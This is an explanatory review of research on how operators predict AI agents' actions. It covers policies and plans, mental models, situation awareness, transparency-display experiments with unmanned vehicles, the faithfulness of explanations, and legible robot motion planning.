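# How human operators can understand and anticipate an AI agent's actions

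## What an operator needs to know about an agent's next action

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, unmanned aircraft, game-playing programs and language-model systems that write and run code. An operator is a person who supervises an agent, directs it or works beside it, and who can stop it, correct it or plan around what it does. To do this well, the operator has to know roughly what the agent is about to do, and often why. Engineers have tried to provide that knowledge through displays, explanations of the agent's choices, plans that the agent announces in advance and methods that decode the internal states of neural networks.

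The problem is older than present-day AI. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that automated agents must be designed from the beginning so that users can see what the agents are doing and will do next, and can redirect them. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, gave the example of flight management systems, the most automated equipment in commercial jets, which often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, writes that the field still lacks an empirically grounded answer to what an agent should show, and argues that the answer varies with how autonomous the agent is and how closely the person and the agent depend on each other.

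A warehouse example illustrates most of the difficulty of anticipating an agent's next action. A robot has to carry a bin to the packing station by one of two aisles. Aisle 1 is short and often cluttered, while aisle 2 is longer and passes the charging point. A worker with a loaded trolley is about to walk in the opposite direction. Neither aisle is wide enough for both, so if they meet, the robot stops and the worker has to back out. A screen on the robot shows an arrow and a line of text. The worker has a handset that can pause the robot or send it to the other aisle, and a few seconds to decide what to do.

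### Policies and plans

The state is everything about the current situation that matters to the task. It includes where the robot is, how much charge its battery holds and which aisles are clear. The robot observes only part of the state, through its sensors. An action is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward, turning or waiting. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In symbols, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the observation, *a* the action and π the policy. If the policy involves chance, π(*a* | *o*) gives the probability of each action. The rule may be ten lines of code or a neural network with millions of numerical weights. Action selection is the computation that determines the agent's next action.

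A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take. To make one, the agent needs a model of the world, which is a way of computing the state that would follow from each action. With such a model, a robot choosing between two routes can compare their predicted travel times and pick the faster. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes behaviour-based agents from goal-based ones. A behaviour-based agent combines simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and heading for a target. It has no model of the world and is often purely reactive. A goal-based agent has a model, so it can predict the result of an action before taking it, and it repeats a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. Designers of goal-based agents typically assume that the model is complete, which may be unrealistic outside closed settings.

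A screen can show a worker the robot's intended route only if the robot has one. A planning robot holds a route that the screen can copy, though it may replace that route a second later. Another robot's policy might simply turn it into whichever aisle looks clearer when it reaches the junction. Ten metres before the junction, nothing inside that robot settles which aisle it will take. If the screen already displays "aisle 2", the prediction must come from another source, such as a simulation that runs the policy forward and records where the simulated robot went. The prediction may be a good one, but it does not report a choice the robot has already made. The two kinds of robot are hard to separate in practice, because many planners recompute after every step, and a neural network might come to do something like looking ahead without anyone having written a planner into it.

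### Joint activity and mutual predictability

The standard account of why people who work together need to predict each other comes from research on human teams. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. In this account, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does, so two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. To coordinate, the parties must be able to predict and redirect each other, and they must have enough common ground, meaning relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. Klein, Woods and colleagues list a further requirement, the Basic Compact, which is an often tacit agreement to keep coordinating and to give notice before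 dropping out.

A warehouse robot probably cannot meet these conditions. It does not intend to work with the worker as a colleague would, and Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no current or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. But the account also covers drivers on a highway, who share no goal apart from self-protection and will probably never meet, yet still depend on predicting one another. The worker is in much the same position with the robot, because the worker's best aisle depends on which aisle the robot takes. That dependence makes prediction matter whether or not the robot has intentions.

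Klein, Feltovich and colleagues say that predicting an action includes estimating how long it will take and how difficult it will be. A worker who knows that the robot will enter aisle 1, but only after a minute of loading, can go through the aisle first. They also note that shared routines make the absence of an expected event informative. If the robot always sounds a chime before it enters aisle 1, silence at the junction suggests that it will enter aisle 2.

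Klein, Woods and colleagues describe two difficulties specific to predicting machines. First, people predict their colleagues partly by asking what they themselves would do, which tends to fail with machines. Second, a machine that adapts can become less predictable. For example, a robot that learns to avoid aisles where it has met people may run more smoothly on average, but the people in those aisles can no longer rely on its old routine, and they may become reluctant to adjust their own habits to a machine that keeps adjusting to them.

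Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into requirements that an engineer can design for. Their central concept is interdependence: the relationships that parties rely on to manage the dependencies between them in joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, in that the work cannot go ahead without the other party, as when the robot needs a person to open a door. Others are soft, such as a warning about a spill in aisle 2, which is optional and useful. To support either sort, they ask for three properties:

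- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to the others. The worker can see the robot's battery level and destination.
- Predictability means that a party's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they choose their own. The worker can count on the robot to stay in aisle 2 once it has turned in.
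- Directability means that the parties can influence each other's behaviour, by commands or by something as slight as a suggestion. The worker can send the robot to the other aisle.

An agent can have one of these properties without another. A robot that always takes aisle 2 is predictable even if its screen is blank. If a robot has a dozen status lights, a worker may be able to observe every detail of its state and still have no idea which way it will turn. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for a sufficient amount of each property, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The sufficient amount is hard to judge. For example, Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds either too early, and so too often, or too late.

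### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is the operator's idea of how the agent behaves. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a theoretical review from 2022, describes mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world, and stresses that a person can "run" one to get a prediction. The worker's model might be that the robot takes the short aisle unless something is in the way. This leaves out the battery, so it fails on some afternoons, but it takes almost no effort to use and is right most of the time. Mental models generally leave out detail in this way to stay easy to use, and they also come to include superstitions. The review repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. Similarly, a worker who once saw the robot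 stop after a wave may keep waving at it for years, even if the wave didn't cause the stop.

Teammates have a shared mental model when their models of the task and of each other are similar enough for each to anticipate the other. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should also require accuracy. Similarity is enough for a convention such as passing on the right in a corridor, but an entire shift can agree about whether a trolley fits through aisle 1 and be wrong. The word "shared" can also mislead when one teammate is a robot, because the robot's half of the model may be no more than a floor map and a table of travel times. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a robot teammate should also have a model of the person, including what the person expects the robot to do.

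Situation awareness is knowing what is going on at a particular moment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation. The worker sees the robot at the junction and an arrow pointing left. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean. The worker understands that left is aisle 2 and that the robot is going that way because its battery is low. Level 3 is projecting what comes next. The worker expects the robot to occupy aisle 2 for the next two minutes and aisle 1 to stay free. The worker chooses an aisle based on this projection, which can be no better than the perception and comprehension it is based on. Researchers later used the same three levels to model what an agent's display should show, as *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy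 teaming effectiveness* (2018) recounts.

Situation awareness, as Endsley defines it, and a mental model both involve prediction, but a mental model persists from one day to the next, while situation awareness arises when a person applies a mental model to what is in front of them. A display therefore cannot supply projection by itself. An experienced worker can use the same arrow to forecast the next two minutes, while a new employee learns only a direction from it. The robot and the worker may also start from different facts. The National Academies committee considers this risk significant because people and AI systems differ in their sensors and probably in how they interpret what they sense. The robot's laser scanner may detect a pallet that the worker cannot see, and the worker may know that a delivery is due in aisle 1 in five minutes, which no sensor can detect.

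### Three links between the computation and the person

A representation, in this case the arrow and the line of text, connects the robot's computation to the worker's decision. Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which is disclosing information ("aisle 2"), from explainability, which is clarifying it ("aisle 2, because aisle 1 is blocked"). Both depend on three links, any of which can fail while the other two work: from the agent's computation to the representation, from the representation to the agent's later actions, and from the representation to the operator's understanding.

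A screen can misreport why a robot chose its route. For example, it might show "aisle 2, because aisle 1 is blocked" when the route software never checked for obstructions and chose aisle 2 because the battery was low and the charger is there. The worker reads the screen correctly, the robot goes down aisle 2, and the worker walks through aisle 1 without incident, squeezing past a few boxes. The next day, someone has tidied aisle 1, so the worker reasons soundly from the explanation that the robot will use it, and takes aisle 2 instead. But the battery is low again, so the robot also takes aisle 2 and meets the worker there.

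Any representation of an agent's computation unavoidably omits some of it. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes explanations of algorithmic predictions as compressed representations. An explanatory method ψ takes the function *h* that the algorithm has learned and returns a sparser version, ψ(*h*), that a person can read. An arrow on a screen drastically compresses a route calculation, omitting the travel times and the battery threshold. A worker who only wants to know which aisle to avoid now can do without that information, but one who wants to know what the robot will do tomorrow needs it. The false reason about the blocked aisle is a different kind of fault, because it adds something that was never in the computation.

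A robot may not do what its screen shows, even when the screen copies its plan exactly. Suppose the planner chooses aisle 2, the screen shows aisle 2, and a worker understands it and sets off down aisle 1. A forklift then blocks aisle 2, the planner switches to aisle 1, and the robot enters from the opposite end, heading straight for the worker, before the screen refreshes. The worker would experience the same thing if the screen showed the planner's route but a separate steering program controlled the wheels without using that route. A faster screen would fix only the first problem, because in the second the displayed route doesn't control the robot.

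The operator also has to see the displayed plan and understand it correctly. Even if the screen shows the robot's actual plan and the robot follows it, a worker who counts aisles from the office end of the building will expect the robot in the wrong place if the software numbers them from the loading dock. The worker may also never look at the screen. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned a staff officer because the technology didn't show whether the officer had noticed it.

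A worker can also read the screen correctly and still reason badly from it. Wan and colleagues point out that when an explanation contradicts people's prior beliefs, they focus on the conflict and pay less attention to other relevant information. A worker convinced that the robot never lets its battery run low might focus on the words "low battery", dismiss the message as a fault and overlook the arrow.

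A good outcome does not show that all the links are sound, because they are separate. A worker who misreads an incorrect display may still end up in the right aisle. A collision shows that something failed, but not where.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability and plan adherence

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or displayed plan reflects the computation that produced the action. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stress that either can occur without the other and consider it dangerous to conflate them. They give the example of a system with an extra component that is trained on sample explanations to write one for each decision. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training guarantees that they match how the system reached the decision.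 They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. The practical danger is overreliance, which means accepting an agent's action or output when one should have questioned it.

Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with being right about the task. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer, which is different from giving a correct argument for that answer. The researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing the two in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts. For example, "Aisle 1 is blocked" may be an excellent reason to take aisle 2, and the one a dispatcher would give, but it is unfaithful if the robot chose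 aisle 2 for some other reason. Conversely, if the robot turns left only because the charger was on the left in the warehouse where engineers trained it, a faithful explanation would report that reason, even though it is a poor one.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the agent's action from what they have been shown. It depends on both the person and the display, so the same screen may score well with a veteran and badly with a new employee. High simulatability does not establish that an explanation is faithful. If aisle 1 happened to be blocked on every afternoon when the battery ran low, the worker could predict the robot perfectly from a false explanation. Wan and colleagues also have reservations about prediction as a goal, because in many real settings people are trying to act rather than learn about the model, and may not set aside their own beliefs as they might in a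 lesson.

Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions carry out the plan it was given or declared. High adherence is not always good, since a robot that keeps to aisle 2 after a shelf has collapsed there adheres perfectly. The worker needs departures from the plan to be rare, or needs to hear about them in time. Researchers have several formulas and tests for each of the four properties.

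Representations also differ in where they come from. A readable policy consists of rules that the robot runs and a person can inspect directly, such as "if the charge is below 30 per cent, take aisle 2". A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a policy that is not readable, such as a neural network. A third kind of representation is read from the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to pick out a chosen piece of information from these numbers, can recover something like "aisle 2" before the robot turns.

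## Displays for operators of unmanned vehicles

Armed forces want a single operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once, such as drones, driverless boats and small ground robots. One person can't steer them all by hand, so an agent proposes which vehicle should go where, or a vehicle picks its own route, and the operator approves, rejects or just watches. During the 2010s, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida ran a series of experiments on what the operator's screen should show. Other groups took up their approach. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) identified 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, eight of which used the Army group's model.

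### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the SAT model, which sorts what a display can show into three levels. These mirror Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. Later experiments often treat uncertainty as a separate layer on top of level 3.

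One of the group's test displays is for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1, the screen shows the mule's position, goal and remaining resources, along with what it perceives of the terrain and the soldiers around it. Level 2 adds an icon for the main "motivator" behind its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 adds the predicted resource use. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes this as a row of red blocks beside a resource icon, with one block for low use and three for severe. Semi-opaque blocks show uncertainty, so one solid block and one faint block mean that use is likely to be low but could be moderate. A hazard with an uncertain location has a larger and fainter halo on the map.

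Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues suggest that a display can skip the reasons when an operator has little time and may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara reviewed the field in 2017. The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues collected don't test it either, because they all add information cumulatively. They can measure how much predictions help when a screen already gives reasons, but not how much predictions help on their own.

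Uncertainty is the hardest information to display. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They recommend ranges or pictures, such as a wide margin around a vehicle's projected path, over bare probabilities, though they concede that the research on the best format is far from clear.

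They also say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less. The aim is for the operator to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Accepting a bad recommendation is misuse, a form of overreliance, and rejecting a good one is disuse. Experimenters can count both errors.

### Accepting or rejecting a plan

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. College students played an operator defending a base with a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. For every mission, an agent proposed two plans, A and B, and ranked A first, and the student chose one. The experiment was part of IMPACT, a larger military project to develop an interface for one person to manage many vehicles.

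Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The basic display showed only the plan, such as which vehicle would search which sector. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a pie-like graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle capability. The third also showed projections and uncertainty, using transparent wedges or vehicle icons and text such as a warning that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

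In three of the eight missions in each block, plan A was the wrong choice. The agent had calculated correctly but lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or a fresh intelligence report, which the student had received in messages before the mission. Four messages arrived each time, and two of them mattered. To catch the error, the student had to compare the information the agent had considered with the messages.

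Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two richer displays and the size of the gain over the basic one, from which the remaining figures follow:

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons, projection and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plan A when it was right | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected plan A when it was wrong | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right choice overall (calculated from the rows above) | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |

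A student who always accepted plan A without reading anything would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 per cent (last row). With the plan alone, students did only slightly better. Reasons helped them judge both good and bad plans. The third display raised correct rejections of bad plans by 14 points, but the two-point difference for good plans was not statistically significant. Each block had only three bad plans, so the average student caught about 2.4 of them instead of 2.0.

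Bhaskara suggests that uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the agent. Operators did not reject more good plans, as would be expected if the information had simply made them warier. A statement about fog may direct attention to messages relevant to fog, but the experiment did not track what students looked at when they changed their minds.

Mercado and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in response time or in workload, which they measured both objectively and with questionnaires. Students trusted the agent's handling of information about equally with every display. The experimenters had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate. Students trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, which showed only the plan, and the middle display did not differ significantly from either. They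 rated both richer displays as more usable than the basic one.

A follow-up study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated projection from uncertainty because the third display had combined them. It compared displays that gave reasons, reasons with projections, and reasons with projections and uncertainty. The uncertainty statements included both what the agent did not know and what it had assumed. For example, the agent could not tell how long a search for a man would take, so it assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly.

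*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. But students took longer to decide this time, probably because they had more to read. An early report on the project, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), also found that usability appeared to drop when the screen showed uncertainty, even as performance improved. Bhaskara cautions that this report did not give the statistics needed to tell whether its differences were significant. The follow-up had no plan-only condition, so it did not repeat the comparison that showed the benefit of giving reasons.

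### Understanding and predicting the vehicle

A correct decision about a plan is only indirect evidence that an operator understands the agent. Of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, just one measured situation awareness, and none tested whether operators had formed an accurate mental model. The Autonomous Squad Member experiments come closer to testing prediction, because the operator has no plan to approve and must track what the mule is doing.

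In the first study, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups. The first group saw a robotic mule's status. The second also saw the hazards and helpful terrain that shaped its reasoning, and the third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The students then answered questions about the mule's activities, and their scores did not differ significantly between displays. Trust rose over the session only in the second group.

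Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues later ran a more sensitive version, in which every participant used all four displays. The first showed only the mule's status, and the others successively added reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring the mule. When it met an obstacle, the simulation paused and they answered questions about its status, reasons and predicted outcomes. They understood the mule's reasons and projected its future state better when the display included predictions than when it showed only status and reasons. The gain in comprehension was medium-sized by the usual convention (an η² of about 0.06). Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload stayed the same across the displays.

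Surprisingly, adding the reasons alone did not significantly improve people's understanding of them. Comprehension rose only when the display also showed the predictions. It may be easier to grasp that the mule is trying to save fuel when the screen also shows its predicted fuel use. The improvement in projection is less surprising and is weaker evidence of understanding, because the questions were about predicted outcomes that the screen displayed. A participant who remembered the red blocks could answer without any idea of how the mule behaves. A stricter test would remove the predictions and ask what the mule will do at a new obstacle.

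### Complacency

Complacency, in this literature, means failing to check an automated system because it usually seems to be right. An operator may miss a problem that the system didn't flag, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Earlier work by the Army group had found that operators made the second kind of error when RoboLeader, an intermediary agent between an operator and a team of robots, ran at a high level of autonomy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked whether showing RoboLeader's reasons would make people check more.

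Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from command. RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route, and some of these recommendations were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw both of these and the age of the report behind the recommendation, such as one hour.

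In the first experiment, the map showed participants events on their current route but nothing about the alternative. Seeing the reason helped the second group, which accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the first without perceiving a higher workload. Bhaskara notes that the second group was also no more likely to reject good recommendations. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. The third group accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than the second and did not differ significantly from the first, which saw no reason.

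More information about the agent's reasoning therefore did not always help, although the experiment can't establish that the amount of information was the problem. Wright and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity in the third message, because operators couldn't tell from it whether an hour-old fog report still held. A clearer message might have produced a different result.

The trust scores from this experiment support the warning that Chen and colleagues gave in 2014. The group that saw the reason alone performed best but had the lowest trust scores, and the group that saw the report's age had the highest. Choosing a display by trust would therefore have meant rejecting the one that led to the best performance.

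The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. This time, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency overall, and differences between people mattered more. People who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency did as well as low scorers when no reasons were shown, but worse than them when reasons appeared. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the reasons hurt the complacent participants more than they helped anyone. Perhaps participants who can already see that the alternative route is worse don't need RoboLeader to tell them about the fog, and a plausible explanation leads inattentive participants to stop checking.

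*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a recommendation itself discourages people from checking the information that supports it. In the study, 142 students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. Some students saw no supporting information, some saw the system's calculated score for each vehicle, and some also saw how the system had arrived at the score. Those who saw how the scores were calculated also had to say whether the calculations were accurate. They judged this correctly 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one, a statistically significant but very small difference.

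Even so, the students chose correctly 89 per cent of the time with advice and 85 per cent without it. Supporting information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, whereas Gegoff and colleagues had predicted that it would help most when people had to decide unaided. However, this difference in benefit was not statistically significant. In this task, removing the advice to keep people alert would have done more harm than good.

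### Conflicting results

The model's developers and outside reviewers have summarised the same research differently. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, wrote that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara, writing in the same year for Australia's defence research agency, found that reasons generally helped but that further layers of information did not reliably add anything. In one study in that review, participants who planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when the display included predictions than when it stopped at reasons.

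Van de Merwe and colleagues, who reviewed more experiments, report an overall trend in favour of transparency. The evidence is strongest for operators who respond to an agent's proposals or who supervise it and can step in. Results are more mixed for people who only monitor. Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and several found no improvement. The findings differ partly because the experiments measured awareness in different ways. One common method pauses the simulation and tests what people know, while another asks them to rate their own awareness. A study that used both found a benefit only with the first, and the reviewers suspect that the second mostly measures confidence.

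The scale of the automation also matters. In Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators, displays that showed the automatic activity of individual components shortened response times and lowered perceived workload. Dedicated screens for an agent that ran the whole plant brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer process deviations with them. Layout may explain some of the difference, because the component displays put the information beside the equipment it described, while the plant-wide agent had separate screens.

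Studies disagree on how transparency affects response time. Mercado and colleagues found no change and Stowers and colleagues found slower decisions, while *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a more recent experiment on managing unmanned vehicles, found faster ones. The students in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment took an average of 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision with no supporting information, 19.9 seconds with the scores, and 15.7 seconds with the scores and the workings. The researchers attributed the faster decisions with the fullest display, compared with the scores alone, to its simple symbols. If they are right, a display's level of transparency is a poor guide to how long it takes to read.

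Findings on uncertainty are just as hard to reconcile. Operators performed best in both IMPACT experiments when the display showed uncertainty, but showing it had no added benefit with the Autonomous Squad Member. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested a label that rated the system as somewhat or highly confident in its advice, and the label did not improve accuracy. The results may differ because the IMPACT display named a specific source of uncertainty, such as the fog, that operators could check against other information, while a confidence label gives them nothing specific to check.

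Transparency has also failed in ways its critics would predict. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites studies in which transparency brought no benefit, and one in which it made people less accurate by biasing them towards agreeing with the automation.

Most of these results come from students. Van de Merwe and colleagues classify the participants in 12 of their 17 experiments as having no expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In a newer experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 professional nautical navigators interpreted the displays of a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. The dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports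 effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on workload, broadly as the student experiments would suggest.

### Where the displayed reasons came from

In the IMPACT laboratory studies, the agent that gave the reasons was a simulation built for the experiment. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes it as an agent that the researchers could quickly reconfigure to convey different levels of transparency, and Stowers and colleagues also call theirs simulated. The agent was wrong in exactly three of the eight missions in every block, which strongly suggests that it followed a prepared script rather than planning each mission as it came. Boyce and colleagues' mule was an icon that moved along a predefined path. The RoboLeader experimenters decided which kinds of reason each group saw, and the agent gave its wrong recommendations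 at set points on the route.

The engineering projects behind these studies were intended to use working planners. For the Autonomous Squad Member, Chen and colleagues describe a goal-reasoning program that generates the robot's states and actions and passes events to the display software. A display connected this way could take the reasons it shows from the computation that chose the action. The experimenters had good reason to use something simpler. To compare displays fairly, they needed every participant to see the same number of errors, and a real planner doesn't make errors at planned times.

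The students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could take every displayed reason as accurate. They had to notice what the agent had left out, but they did not have to judge whether vehicle speed had influenced its preference for plan A. The 14-point gain in correct rejections therefore applies to a display whose reasons the experimenters had guaranteed were accurate. A display on a working vehicle might give a reason that played no part in the choice, like the warehouse robot's blocked aisle. An operator who carefully compared that reason with an intelligence report could still reject a good plan.

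Gegoff and colleagues did include false information. On 17.5 per cent of missions, their system overlooked or miscalculated a factor, such as traffic on a vehicle's route, badly enough to recommend the wrong vehicle. The mistake appeared in the displayed calculation, so a student who checked the figures could find it. The display was inaccurate about the world but faithful to the simulated calculation, since the wrong figures led to the wrong advice. An unfaithful display would be harder to catch, because it could show a correct calculation next to a recommendation produced some other way, and a student checking the figures would find no error. None of these experiments tested an unfaithful display, so they provide no estimate of how often operators would notice one or how much worse their decisions would be.

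## Robots that plan around what people expect

In the operator experiments, the agent chose a plan first and a display then described it. A robot's planner can also take the observer into account while choosing what to do. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) describes two ways of doing this. The robot can act as people expect, or it can communicate with them to change what they expect. Both need an estimate of the person's mental model, which the planner uses as an input to its calculations.

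### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two properties can conflict. Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for the right-hand one of two packing stations. A worker who knows this expects it to drive straight there. But the first few metres of that path look much like the start of a trip to the left-hand station, so a worker who doesn't know the destination can infer it sooner if the robot swings wide to the right.

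Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into a formula. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, and that a path becomes exponentially less probable in the observer's eyes as its cost rises. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*. Let *C* be the cost of the path so far, and let *V*<sub>G</sub>(*X*) be the lowest possible cost of getting from a point *X* to a goal *G*. By Bayes' rule, and an approximation that replaces all possible onward paths with the cheapest one, the probability that the observer assigns to *G* is

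P(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) · exp(−*C* − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*)) · P(*G*)

P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponents combine into the detour, which is the cost of reaching *G* by way of the path so far minus the cost of going there directly. A smaller detour makes the goal more probable.

For example, put the two packing stations 10 metres apart and each 13 metres from the robot, measure cost as distance in metres, and treat the stations as equally likely at the start. The table compares two ways of spending the first 3 metres of a trip to the right-hand station:

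| After 3 metres | Straight towards the right-hand station | Sideways to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Detour if the goal is the right-hand station | 0 m | 2.17 m |
| Detour if the goal is the left-hand station | 1.09 m | 4.42 m |
| exp(−detour), right and left | 1 and 0.335 | 0.115 and 0.012 |
| Probability of the right-hand station | 75% | 91% |

The sideways start makes the trip 15.2 metres long instead of 13. To plan legible motion, the robot scores each path by the average probability that an observer would assign to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part. It begins with the most predictable path and adjusts it to raise the score. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the resulting exaggeration resembles a technique animators use, although nobody programmed it in.

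The formula compares the listed goals only with each other, so a robot should exaggerate only up to a point. In the table, the sideways start is an inefficient way to reach either station, but the calculation still gives 91 per cent. A real worker might decide that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how inefficient the path may become. In their tests with novices, exaggeration made the goal clearer up to that limit, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

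A planner also has to know what the observer counts as efficient. In an online experiment with 432 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos of a dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB, each reaching for one of two objects. People inferred the goal better from legible paths, averaging 6.75 on a scale that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for predictable paths. Random guessing would score 2.5, and the effect was small by statistical convention. The direct path matched people's expectations better than the legible one for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, and each gave a different path and a different reason. One thought that HERB's large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

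### Legible motion in a shared task

Recognising a robot's goal is easier in a video than while working beside the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person did the task with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main measurements came from the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

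Participants identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They had to act on their guess while the arm was still moving, so this was a direct improvement in prediction. The total time to complete the order did not differ by a statistically significant amount, partly because some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage.

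Functional motion did by far the worst, but the comparison was harsh because the functional planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set. They wanted to represent cases in which a path misleads people by accident. Participants still read purpose into the path. Some thought the robot was searching for a cup, and one said the robot had "tricked me".

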